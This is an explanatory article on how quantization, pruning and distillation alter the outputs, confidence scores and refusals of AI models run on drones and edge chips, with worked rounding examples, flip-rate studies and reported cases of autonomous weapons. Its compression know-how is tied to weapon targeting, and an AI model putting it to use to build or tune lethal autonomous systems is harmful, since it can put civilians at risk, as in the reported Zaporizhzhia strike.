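# How Quantization, Pruning and Distillation Change the Behavior of AI Models on Drones and Edge Devices

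## Why models are made smaller before they fly on a drone

Model compression makes a trained AI model smaller so that it can run on a computer with little memory and little power. Engineers compress models for phones, cars, satellites and drones. The practice is common because the smaller model often scores about as well as the original on standard tests. But its parameters differ from those of the model its developer tested, and it can differ in what it detects, how confident its outputs are and, for a language model, which requests it refuses. Nearly all public measurements of these differences come from civilian models, so any conclusion about weapons drawn from them is an inference.

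A model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, that are learned during training. A program called a runtime loads the weights into a chip's memory and takes an input such as a camera frame. It then computes layer after layer of intermediate numbers, called activations, until it produces an output, such as a box around a truck or the next word of a plan. The *full model* is the model as its developer trained and first tested it, usually with 16 or 32 bits for each number. A *compressed model* is a smaller version made from the full one. The drone carries a *fielded artifact*, which is one exact file that one runtime executes on one chip.

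### Why the computing happens on board

In a war, the enemy can jam the link between a drone and the data center that analyzes its video. War on the Rocks, making the case for autonomy, argues that a machine needs enough computing of its own to operate alone where neither the data link nor the GPS signal is dependable. *Onboard AI* (Miller and Lohn, 2023), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, adds that a shared computing hub is itself a target. If the enemy destroys it, every device that depends on it loses its AI functions, and the radio traffic to and from the hub can expose a soldier's position.

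Delay is a problem even on a good link. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the Swedish startup Scaleout, describes a drone that films at 30 frames a second, flies at roughly 20 meters a second, and can tolerate a delay of at most 30 milliseconds for each detection. The drone travels about 60 centimeters in that time. If a distant server took half a second to return an answer, the drone would already be about ten meters past the scene it described.

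A drone's model has to run on an edge device, a small computer that processes data where it is collected. Miller and Lohn name processing speed as the main limit on such devices, followed closely by working memory, and attribute both to constraints on size, weight and power. The graphics boards that run the best detection models are too heavy for a small drone to lift and need more power than its battery can supply.

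Memory is the easiest of these limits to calculate. A model with 10 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits (two bytes), takes 20 gigabytes (GB). A common compressed format uses about 4.5 bits per weight, with four for the rounded number and an average of half a bit for the scaling factors used in rounding. The same model then takes 10 billion times 4.5 bits, divided by eight bits per byte, or about 5.6 GB.

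| Weights in the model | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4.5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 billion | 6.4 GB | 3.2 GB | 1.8 GB |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4.5 GB |
| 10 billion | 20 GB | 10 GB | 5.6 GB |
| 100 billion | 200 GB | 100 GB | 56 GB |

A small module such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano has about 8 GB of memory. The 10-billion-weight model does not fit in 8 GB at 16 or 8 bits per weight, but it does at 4.5 bits, with about 2.4 GB left for the activations, the operating system and the camera software. A 100-billion-weight model does not fit at any precision in the table.

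The small networks that find objects in images are usually limited by speed rather than memory, since many of them have only a few million weights. Miller and Lohn compared the largest and smallest versions of YOLOv7, a widely used family of open-source detectors, by mean average precision, a score that depends on both naming an object correctly and drawing its box in the right place. The largest reached about 57% but needed hardware that no small drone can carry. The smallest was 25 times smaller and needed a sixtieth of the calculations, so it could run on a low-power chip, but it reached only 38.7%. Picking a small network and training it at that size from the start therefore loses accuracy, and compression is an attempt to lose less.

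Making a model smaller sometimes barely affects its performance. In 2020 the European Space Agency flew a model on a briefcase-sized satellite to detect clouds in pictures, after lowering the numerical precision of both the calculations and the images. Miller and Lohn report that this had a negligible effect on performance and that the model was 96% accurate in orbit. They attribute the result to the simplicity of the task. Spotting a cloud is much easier than telling one armored vehicle from another through fog, and they warn that lowering precision may degrade models that do harder tasks.

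### Three ways to shrink a model, and two meanings of one word

Quantization rounds a network's numbers to a small set of values so that they can be stored or computed with fewer bits. Engineers either round a trained model (post-training quantization) or simulate the rounding during training so that the model adapts to it (quantization-aware training).

Pruning removes weights, channels or whole layers that score low on some measure of importance. Engineers usually then train the remaining network a little more to recover part of the lost accuracy.

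Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. The smaller model has its own weights, none of which corresponds to a particular weight in the larger model.

A developer can combine all three, for instance by distilling a model, pruning the result and then rounding it.

The word "calibration" is confusing here because engineers use it for two unrelated things. *Calibration data* are the sample inputs used to set the rounding ranges in post-training quantization. *Confidence calibration* is the match between a model's confidence scores and how often it is right. If a detector is well calibrated, about eighty of every hundred detections it marks at 80% are correct. A model quantized with carefully chosen calibration data can still have badly calibrated confidence scores.

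### What is known about the models in three weapons

In January 2026, a drone found several objects on a snow-covered test range in Karlskoga, Sweden, ranked an armored engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The drone was part of ALMA, a BAE Systems Bofors program for cheap loitering munitions, and Scaleout supplied the onboard AI. People had set the mission's parameters and pressed a button to start it. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* adds that a pilot stood by with a continuous connection and did not intervene.

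Scaleout has published technical details of an arctic strike demonstration at Karlskoga, which Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* treats as a separate event. An Airolit S1 drone ran YOLOv8 Nano, a very small detector, on a Jetson Orin Nano with a delay of about 30 milliseconds. The ALMA drone may have run a different model. Scaleout gives little detail about compression even for the Airolit flight. It says its models were optimized with TensorRT, Nvidia's software for preparing and running networks on its chips, but TensorRT supports several precisions, and Scaleout doesn't say how many bits the numbers had. It reports that the deployed system's position estimates in the field came within one to two meters of the target, but gives no rate of missed or false detections before or after conversion.

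Scaleout's description shows how a small change in the detector's output could affect later steps. The software averages successive position estimates, giving more weight to detections with higher confidence. After losing sight of a target, the software steers toward it again only when a new detection passes a confidence threshold. If compression changed the confidence scores, it could therefore change the position estimate and when the drone resumes pursuit, even if the detector still named every object correctly. Scaleout has not reported such an effect, but the design makes it possible.

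Scout AI, an American startup, works at a much larger scale. In a test in central California, its system sent out a ground vehicle, which released drones, and one of the drones destroyed an unarmed truck. Jacobs reports in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* that a model of more than 100 billion parameters (weights) planned the mission and delegated it to models of around 10 billion on the ground vehicle and the drones. Each smaller model needs 20 GB at 16 bits, by the arithmetic above. So either the drones carried a fairly capable board or someone had compressed the models, but Jacobs does not report which. Scout AI's chief executive, Colby Adcock, says the company retrains existing foundation models (large general-purpose models) for planning and perception, though Jacobs does not name them. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who favors military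 use of AI, says in the same article that it is difficult to verify that such models behave reliably.

The third weapon is a cheap fixed-wing Russian drone called Molniya. On 6 July 2026, a group of about six attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and one of them killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts believe the drones chose their final targets without a pilot. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none was transmitting. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin computers. The computer from the fatal drone was unencrypted, so investigators could read its terrain images and its code, which listed the kinds of target the software had been trained to recognize. The evidence is limited because it comes from Ukrainian officials and forensic teams,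 and the wreckage that reporters photographed came from two other drones.

An operator had apparently sent the drone toward the gas station, leaving the software to pick out a target such as a propane tank on arrival. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. On that account, the immediate failure was in the flight path, and even a perfect detector might not have changed the outcome.

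No public evidence shows that compression caused those deaths. The published accounts do not give the Molniya model's architecture, size or numerical precision, or establish that anyone had compressed it. There is also no public information on how the makers of any of these three systems tested a model after making it smaller. The cases show only that developers are putting learned models on small boards inside weapons, and that the public cannot tell what happened to those models between training and flight.

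They are also not typical of the war so far. According to Meduza, armies have used machine vision at scale only for the last stretch of an attack, to stay locked on a target that an operator has already chosen. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser in Ukraine now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), said that autonomy with little or no human intervention still falls short of its promise, Defense Daily reported in *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*.

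### Which models will fit, and when

*General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, by the research organization GovAI, gives the fullest public forecast of when drones could carry models as capable as today's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. GovAI finds that today's frontier models need too much memory for drones. If current hardware limits and efficiency trends hold, it expects that equally capable systems will not fit on most drones for at least one to three years. This forecast covers only what a drone could physically carry. GovAI also judges that large general models are too slow for many fast tasks and have not yet proved reliable in variable conditions, while small, narrow models are quick but cannot handle many of the complex decisions needed on a battlefield.

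GovAI therefore expects the most sophisticated autonomy to appear first on computers outside the drone and on a few large, expensive aircraft, while mass-produced drones carry something more limited. Scout AI's pairing of a big planner with smaller models on the vehicles looks like an early example. GovAI also assumes that efficiency will keep improving. Some of that improvement will come from better small models trained from scratch, and some, very probably, from compression. If so, developers will still need to compress models as chips improve, because the models people want to fly will keep growing too.

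### Who compresses, and who tested

GovAI also explains why drone makers often start from somebody else's model. The leading American AI companies keep their weights private, restrict military uses, and put little effort into making their models run outside data centers. They may also refuse to let their weights into a combat zone, where an enemy could recover them. An open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, removes most of these obstacles. NVIDIA's *What Are the Best Platforms for Running Open-Source AI Models on Drones* markets the Jetson line for running these models on drones. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Russian developers build government and military applications on the Western models Llama and Mistral and the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek, and do not train large models of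 their own.

The developer of an open-weight model tests the full model, publishes the results and releases the file. Another firm may then compress it, and yet another may retrain it on military images or convert it for a particular board. DroneXL (2025) describes one commercial example, ChickBrain, as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B cut down to 3.2 billion parameters, and presents it as a candidate for delivery drones. At 16 bits, the cut reduces the file from 16 GB to 6.4 GB. The smaller model reportedly beats the original on benchmarks of language comprehension and mathematics, but those benchmarks do not show whether it refuses the same requests or fails on the same inputs. Meta's own tests do not show this either, because Meta tested a different set of weights.

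The firm that assembles the drone is often badly placed to fill the gap. *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 47 experts on non-military drones, describes integrators who increasingly work with black-box AI services and so cannot reason about how these will fail or verify that they behave correctly. An integrator with an open-weight file can at least run whatever tests it likes on the finished product. But it may not have the original developer's test data or people who know what to look for, and the developer, who has both, has probably never worked with the drone's board.

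Scaleout is a partial exception, because it adapts, packages and distributes its models itself and could test each version on the hardware that will run it. It would have many versions to test, since its chief executive, Andreas Hellander, has spoken of releasing several in a single day or operation, according to an interview relayed in TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems*.

Suppose a developer tests a full-size model at 16 bits, measuring how precisely it detects vehicles and how reliable its confidence scores are or, if it is a language model, how often it refuses dangerous requests. Someone else then rounds the weights, removes a few layers, converts the file for a Jetson and installs it on a drone. Which of the developer's test results still hold for the installed model?

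## How quantization rounds a network's numbers

Quantization changes nearly every weight in a model by a small amount. A network adds up many products of weights and inputs, so the errors partly cancel and often don't change the output. When they don't cancel, the network's decision can change, as an example with four weights can show.

### A worked example

Suppose part of a network multiplies each of four inputs by a weight and adds the products, and a positive sum means "vehicle". The weights are 0.31, −0.12, 0.05 and −0.80, and the inputs are 2, 1, 3 and 0.78. In the full model, the sum is 0.62 − 0.12 + 0.15 − 0.624 = +0.026, just above zero, so the output is "vehicle".

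To store these weights in 4 bits, the conversion software first chooses a range. The largest weight, ignoring signs, is 0.80, so the range runs from −0.80 to 0.80. Four bits can encode 16 integers, and the simplest scheme uses the 15 from −7 to 7. The scale, s, is the distance between neighboring allowed values, here 0.80/7, or about 0.114. The software divides each weight by the scale and rounds to the nearest integer, q = round(w/s). If an integer fell outside −7 to 7, the software would clip it to the nearer limit, but here the range covers every weight. The file stores the integers and one copy of the scale. When the model runs, the runtime multiplies each integer by the scale to get the reconstructed weight, s·q.

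| Input | Full weight | 4-bit integer | 4-bit weight | 8-bit integer | 8-bit weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | 3 | 0.343 | 49 | 0.309 |
| 1 | −0.12 | −1 | −0.114 | −19 | −0.120 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0.050 |
| 0.78 | −0.80 | −7 | −0.800 | −127 | −0.800 |
| **Sum** | **+0.026** | | **−0.053** | | **+0.025** |

At 4 bits, the sum becomes negative and the decision reverses. Rounding 0.31 up adds 0.066 to the sum, but rounding 0.05 down to zero removes 0.15. At 8 bits, the scale is 0.80/127, or about 0.0063, and the decision does not change. The 4-bit error reverses the decision only because the full model's sum was so close to zero. If the sum had been +0.5, an error of the same size would not have changed the decision. The number of decisions that reverse in a real model therefore depends on how many are this close.

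No weight lies between 0.31 and 0.80, so the symmetric range wastes some of its values. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017) describes a scheme for Google's TensorFlow Lite that can shift the range by adding a zero point, z, the integer that stands for exactly zero. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the full procedure as q = clip(round(w/s) + z, q_min, q_max), with the reconstructed weight equal to s(q − z).

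In the example, 16 integers now cover −0.80 to 0.31, so s = 1.11/15 = 0.074 and z = 11. The weights become 0.296, −0.148, 0.074 and −0.814, and the sum is +0.031, which restores the original decision, still at 4 bits.

The label "4-bit" doesn't specify how a model's scale is set or how ties are rounded, and either can decide a close case. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) divides the largest weight by 8 instead of 7, which makes the scale 0.1 and puts 0.05 halfway between two allowed values. The sum is −0.124 if the software rounds the tie down and +0.176 if it rounds up. Jacob and colleagues warned about an ARM instruction that always rounds ties upward, because the resulting bias had caused significant losses of accuracy.

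### Outliers and the number of scales

The weight −0.80 is an outlier, and it sets the scale for the three smaller weights. Those three become 0.310, −0.133 and 0.044 if they are given their own scale of 0.31/7. The error in the sum then falls from 0.079 to 0.030, which is still slightly more than the margin, so the sum comes to −0.004 and the decision still reverses.

Engineers can use one scale for a whole tensor (an array of weights or activations), one for each channel (the weights that produce one output feature), or one for each short group of weights. Jacob and colleagues used one per tensor and reported that simple post-training quantization can fail when an outlier makes all the other weights less precise, or when the channels in a layer differ in range by more than 100 times. If one channel's largest weight is a hundredth of the layer's largest, 8-bit rounding leaves that channel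 only three values: −1, 0 and 1 times the scale. Using a separate scale for each small group avoids much of this loss of precision but takes more storage, since a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight.

Activations have the same problem, and finer scales for the weights don't fix it. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026), a study of cucumber measurement on two small boards, describes a detector that found nothing after quantization. The network put box coordinates and confidence scores into one output tensor with a single scale. If the coordinates ran to 640 pixels, an 8-bit scale would have steps of about 5, and every score between 0 and 1 would round to zero. According to the study, no choice of calibration data could fix this. The detectors RT-DETR and YOLOv10 also combine coordinates and scores in this way. A total failure like this one is easy to notice in a ground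 test.

### Rounding weights only, or activations too

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it reads its weights from memory for each one. On a desktop graphics card, Lin and colleagues measured 310 milliseconds to generate 20 tokens with a 7-billion-weight model, against 10 milliseconds to process a 200-token prompt. Memory traffic limited the speed of generation. Engineers therefore often store a language model's weights in 4 bits and keep its activations at 16, a combination called W4A16. The runtime has to convert each weight back before multiplying, but it moves about a quarter as much data as 16-bit weights would require.

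Computing speed usually limits small image detectors, so engineers often round their activations as well as their weights. In Jacob and colleagues' W8A8 scheme, the chip multiplies 8-bit weights by 8-bit activations, adds the products in 32 bits and rounds the result to 8 bits for the next layer. Each layer adds rounding error to the errors from earlier layers.

Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether rounding weights or rounding activations reduces accuracy more. In *Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhao, Liu and Li (2020) traced the loss of accuracy in integer networks to the activations. Jacob and colleagues found that weights were more sensitive than activations to a reduction in bits. On a test of recognizing facial attributes, precision fell by 11.4% with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, but by only 3.5% with 8-bit weights and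 4-bit activations. Both results can be true, because activations may cause most of the loss at 8 bits while weights cause more of it at 4.

Researchers have recently used several of these combinations on small devices. *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) uses 8-bit integers for a detector meant for cars. *EdgeZSAD* (2026) runs an anomaly detector with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations on the IQ9075, an edge processor. *On-Device Qwen2.5* (2025) runs a language model with 4-bit weights on the small KV260 board, with one scale for each group of 128 weights. Lin and colleagues ran models with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, the family of computers found in the Molniya drones. These chips may also accept other formats.

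### How calibration data set the activation ranges

The conversion software can read the range of the weights from the model file, but the range of the activations depends on what the camera sees. Dynamic quantization adds computation to every run because it calculates a new activation range for each input, but *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025) describes it as often more accurate. Static quantization sets the ranges beforehand, using activations recorded while the full model processes the calibration data.

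A range narrower than the widest one recorded is sometimes better. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) explains that a narrow range clips more values, while a wide one has a larger scale and therefore allows larger rounding errors, up to half the scale. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, searched for the clipping thresholds that gave the smallest counting error on clean calibration images, without the corruptions that the benchmark also tests.

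Suppose an engineer calibrates a drone's detector on summer scenes, and the largest activation in some layer is 6. With 8 bits covering the range from 0 to 6, the rounding error is at most about 0.012. Over snow, the same layer produces a 9, which the quantizer clips to 6. That error of 3 is about 250 times the largest rounding error. If the difference between 6 and 9 helped the original model recognize a vehicle, the quantized model can no longer use it.

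Clipping may not be the main problem. Cha, Kwon and Lee (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration*, froze the activation ranges of an image classifier and then gave it corrupted photographs. Accuracy was 55.6% at full precision and 28.4% with 3-bit weights and activations. The rounding error did not grow on the corrupted images, but the corruption had narrowed the gap between the scores of the top two labels, so the same error changed more labels. Activations in many channels also shifted or bunched together, so different values rounded to the same integer. Adjusting the activations back toward their original averages and spreads recovered more than six percentage points of accuracy at every quantized setting. Three bits is far coarser than the usual 8, so the loss at 8 bits should be much smaller.

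Clipping mattered more in the financial forecasting models studied in *Calibration Bets on the Past* (2026). Quantization did unusual damage to their forecasts for 2020, when markets were under stress. When ranges were set at the 99th percentile of past activations, the mismatch between calibration and test data explained roughly a quarter to half of the extra damage. The rest remained even after calibration on 2020 data, because a fixed percentile still clipped the most extreme values.

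Neither study used aerial images, so applying their results to a drone in winter is an inference. Recalibrating on snowy scenes would probably improve the quantization ranges, but it would not restore margins that the snow itself had narrowed.

The amount of calibration data matters too. *PTQ4SAM3* (2026) quantized SAM 3, a model that outlines objects in images and video, to 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. On a test of finding an object from a description, the quantized model scored 65.4 with 8 calibration images, 70.2 with 32 and 72.5 with 1,024. For language models, *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) found that what the calibration set contained mattered more than its size.

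### GPTQ, AWQ and the GGUF formats

Rounding each weight to the nearest allowed value keeps the weights close to the originals, but it matters more that each layer's output stays close. Many post-training methods therefore minimize the reconstruction error, ‖WX − ŴX‖², where W is a layer's original weights, Ŵ is the rounded weights, and X is the inputs the layer receives when the model runs on the calibration data. This error doesn't measure missed vehicles or refused requests, so a method can make it small on average and still reverse a decision that had a thin margin.

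*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method of the same name for large language models. It rounds a layer's weights one column at a time, and after each column it adjusts the weights not yet rounded to offset the rounding error. In the four-weight example, rounding 0.31 up makes the sum too high, so GPTQ would lower the remaining weights a little before rounding them. The size of each adjustment depends on how the inputs vary together in the calibration data, which in the paper was 128 passages of ordinary web text.

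Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A 175-billion-weight model had a perplexity of 8.34 at 16 bits, 8.37 at 4 bits with GPTQ, and 10.54 at 4 bits with plain rounding.

AWQ is based on Lin and colleagues' finding that a small share of a model's weights matters far more than the rest. When they rounded a 6.7-billion-weight model to 3 bits, its perplexity rose from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping 1% of the weights at 16 bits lowered it to 11.39, but only if they picked the weights that multiply large activations. Picking the largest weights barely helped.

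Mixing 3-bit and 16-bit weights is awkward for a chip, so AWQ protects the important weights by scaling them up before rounding. If it doubles a weight and halves the matching input, their product stays the same. The doubled weight's rounding error is usually about as large as before, but it now multiplies a halved input, so its effect is roughly halved. Too much scaling stretches the range and increases the rounding errors of other weights in the group, so AWQ tries several scaling strengths and keeps the one with the smallest error in the layer's output. It reached 11.39 without any 16-bit weights.

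AWQ depends less on the calibration data than GPTQ does because it needs only the average activation sizes from that data. Lin and colleagues calibrated on medical abstracts and tested on business emails, and then did the reverse. Perplexity was 0.5 to 0.6 higher with AWQ than when the calibration and test data matched, and 2.3 to 4.9 higher with GPTQ. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) also found that the subject of the calibration data strongly affected GPTQ but had little effect on the other methods it tested.

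GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers. Its k-quants mainly change how the file stores the scales. In the Q4_K format, according to *Explanation of the new k-quant methods*, each block of 32 weights has its own 6-bit scale and 6-bit minimum, and eight blocks form a super-block of 256 weights. Modular's *block_Q4_K* lists 128 bytes for the rounded weights, 12 bytes for the block scales and minimums, and two 16-bit numbers for the super-block. The total is 144 bytes per super-block, or 4.5 bits per weight.

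A whole file usually needs more bits per weight, because llama.cpp keeps some parts of the model at higher precision. Kurt converted Llama 3.1 8B to the common Q4_K_M format, and the file was 69.41% smaller than the 16-bit version, which works out to about 4.9 bits per weight. At that rate, a 10-billion-weight model takes 6.1 GB instead of 5.6 GB, leaving 1.9 GB free on an 8 GB Jetson.

Kurt's results also show that formats with the same nominal number of bits can differ in accuracy. On grade-school math problems, three versions that all count as "3-bit" scored between 68.3% and 74.1%. The full model scored 77.6% and the Q4_K_M version 77.4%.

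### Training with simulated rounding

In quantization-aware training as Jacob and colleagues describe it, the network computes its output with rounded weights and activations but keeps the underlying weights at full precision, so that training can still change them in small steps. They recommend not rounding activations at first, sometimes for as many as two million steps, until their ranges settle.

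Training relies on gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. Rounding erases most small changes. With a scale of 0.114, for example, 0.05 and 0.051 both round to zero. The gradient of the rounding step is therefore zero almost everywhere, and training would stall. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which *Starting Positions Matter* (2025) calls simple and surprisingly effective. It rounds the weights when computing the output, but when computing gradients it treats rounding as if it left each number unchanged.

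In the example, the gradients might push the underlying weight from 0.05 to just above 0.057, which is half the scale. The weight would then round to 0.114 instead of zero, and the sum would rise from −0.053 to +0.290. The decision would be right again, but the sum would be farther from the full model's +0.026 than it was before. This can happen because training usually rewards correct answers, whether or not the sums behind them match the full model's. A compressed model trained this way can therefore score better than one that was only rounded, while resembling the full model less.

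Post-training quantization takes minutes, according to *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety*, while quantization-aware training takes more computing but preserves accuracy better. Jacob and colleagues found that rounding a finished model worked well for large networks but significantly reduced accuracy in small ones, so the extra training is most useful for the small detectors that drones carry. Lin and colleagues consider that training too computationally demanding for large language models, so a drone's language model is more likely to have had only post-training quantization.

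## Changed decisions behind unchanged accuracy

Two models can be equally accurate and still fail on different inputs. Suppose a developer runs a full model and its compressed version on the same 1,000 images. The full model gets 900 right. The compressed model gets 40 of those wrong, but it gets 38 right that the full model got wrong.

| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong | Total |
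|---|---|---|---|
| Full model right | 860 | 40 | 900 |
| Full model wrong | 38 | 62 | 100 |
| Total | 898 | 102 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 90.0% to 89.8%, a *shift* of −0.2 percentage points, but the result changes between correct and incorrect on 78 images, or 7.8%. Each of these is a *flip*, an input for which the compressed model's decision differs from the full model's. The 62 images that both models got wrong may include more flips, since one model may have labeled a tractor "bus" and the other "tank".

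A developer can't tell from the two accuracy figures how many outcomes changed. Totals of 900 and 898 correct could come from only 2 changed outcomes, or from 202 if the compressed model corrected all 100 of the full model's errors and made 102 new ones. To find the actual number, the developer needs to do a paired comparison, running both models on the same inputs and comparing their results for each one.

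### How many decisions change

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) introduced flips, the percentage of answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right when a language model is compressed. They applied six quantization schemes to chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families and tested them on seven sets of questions. Accuracy stayed within about 2% of the 16-bit original, but flips were often 5% or more and reached 13.6%. Only GPTQ with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations had almost none. Also counting changes from one wrong answer to another would raise the flip figures on multiple-choice questions by 20 to 40%.

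Developers usually want a compressed model to replace the original without users noticing. Dutta and colleagues therefore argue for measuring how much the compressed model differs from the original, as well as how capable it is. Two measures of this difference are flips and KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models assign to each token. The two measures ranked compressed models almost identically on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Perplexity has the same weakness as accuracy because it averages over tokens, so better predictions of some tokens can offset worse predictions of others.

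Dutta and colleagues accept that flips don't matter when accuracy is unchanged and the benchmark closely matches the real task. In open-ended dialogue, however, they found that models with many flips wrote noticeably worse answers. The evidence for this is more limited, since it comes from 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scored and from the researchers' own reading.

Flips are also common in image classifiers. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) rounded ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, to 8 bits and ran it on 7,854 photographs. One standard conversion corrected 102 of the full model's errors and introduced 114 new ones, so accuracy fell by only 0.15 points. The top label changed on 4.07% of the photographs, or about 320, so roughly 100 of the changes were from one wrong label to another. When Rane repeated the conversion with different calibration data, the two 8-bit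 versions disagreed on 3.44% of the photographs. A flip rate measured on one version therefore does not show which images will flip in the next.

At 8 bits the rate can be much lower, but many flips still appear in a large enough test. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compared 8-bit and 16-bit versions of three language models on 307,900 decisions. Accuracy moved by at most 0.018 points, yet between 948 and 1,240 answers changed in each direction, from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

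Compression methods with similar accuracy can also differ widely in how many answers they flip. *HiFA4* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more careful way to round part of a language model's computation to 4 bits. For one model with 8 billion weights, it narrowed the average accuracy gap to the full model from 1.12 points with direct rounding to 0.70. The share of changed answers on MMLU fell by about half, from 16.3% to 8.2%.

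### Why gains offset losses

Rounding errors correct almost as many answers as they spoil, even though a four-option question has three wrong options, which makes a random change seem much more likely to do harm. Dutta and colleagues explain this balance by the margin, the gap in score between the option a model chooses and the next best one. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model on MMLU, the average margin was 0.758 when the answer was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, so wrong answers were easier to change. After 4-bit rounding, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones.

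Suppose such a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. At those rates, it loses 30 right answers and changes 53 of its 400 wrong ones. If it picked among the remaining options at random, about a third of the 53 changed answers, or 18, would become correct. Dutta and colleagues found that the share was typically higher than a third, because the remaining options are not equally likely. If half became correct, the model would gain about 26 right answers, nearly offsetting the 30 it lost.

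The correct decisions a model gains under compression need not balance those it loses. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, studied reward models, which score answers so that a developer can pick the better of two. When quantized to 4 bits, one model with a billion weights lost 60 correct decisions and gained 59, out of 2,985 pairs. Its accuracy went from 88.41% to 88.38%, although 4.0% of its decisions had changed. That was the most evenly balanced case. Losses outnumbered gains in all 24 combinations of six models and four 4-bit methods in the main comparison, sometimes by about three to one. A highly accurate model has few errors left to correct, so a good target recognizer would probably also lose more correct decisions than it gained.

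### Margins and rounding noise

In the four-weight example, 4-bit rounding reversed the decision because the error in the sum was larger than the margin. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (2026) uses the same idea to guarantee that the compressed model keeps the correct answer if no option's score changes by more than η and the correct option leads by more than 2η. If scores change by at most 0.05, any lead above 0.10 preserves the answer. But a developer can rarely know the largest change that any future input will produce, so most researchers treat the errors statistically.

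Let m be the full model's margin between two options. Rounding adds an error ε, which makes the new margin m + ε, and the decision flips if the error carries the margin past zero. Assume that the errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, with standard deviation σ, and do not depend on m. Then

P(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x.

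| Margin divided by σ | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% |

Rounding a given weight is deterministic, and the same model file normally gives the same answer to the same picture on the same hardware and software. The probability describes a group of inputs. If 100 pictures all have a margin equal to σ, the formula predicts that about 16 of them will flip.

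The flip rate over a whole test set depends on σ and on how many inputs are near a tie. When margins are spread evenly near zero, the rate is about 0.4 × ρ × σ, where ρ is the share of inputs per unit of margin. If 1% of inputs fall in each 0.01 step of margin, ρ is 1, and noise with σ = 0.05 flips the decision on about 2% of inputs.

According to the derivation in *QuantiBias* (2026), each extra bit under simple rounding halves the distance between allowed values and so halves σ. Going from 4 bits to 6 should therefore cut flips to about a quarter. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, measured a slightly smaller reduction, from 4.3% to 1.3%, when they tested a 421-million-weight text classifier on questions like those in its training data. The rule fails at very low precision, where Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, found breakpoints at which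 behavior changes abruptly instead of degrading in proportion.

For one photograph in Rane's test, the full model gave "golden retriever" a probability of 0.14 and "cocker spaniel" 0.12. After one 8-bit conversion, "cocker spaniel" had 0.16 and "golden retriever" 0.12. Both versions gave both labels low probabilities, and the two were so nearly tied that a small error was enough to change the label.

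### Where the formula works and where it fails

Shewale and colleagues tested the formula on eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, using up to four 4-bit methods on each. They measured σ as the standard deviation of the change in margin between the full and compressed models, without fitting it to the flips. In each of the 30 combinations of model and method, between 89% and 100% of flips had margins smaller than 2σ, a range they call the vulnerability window.

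The formula was less accurate for the number of decisions that would flip. Its predicted rate was too high in all 30 combinations, typically by 20 to 45%, and Shewale and colleagues do not explain why. For the smallest model in one 4-bit format, they estimated σ from half of the test pairs and predicted that 11.8% of the other half would flip, but only 7.5% did.

They also tested three language models that judge by choosing answer "A" or "B". For these judges, the formula predicted too few flips in two of six cases. The larger error was for a 3-billion-weight judge, with a predicted flip rate of 23.6% and an actual rate of 37.6%. Decisions with margins of three to five σ were flipping, although almost none would under a bell curve.

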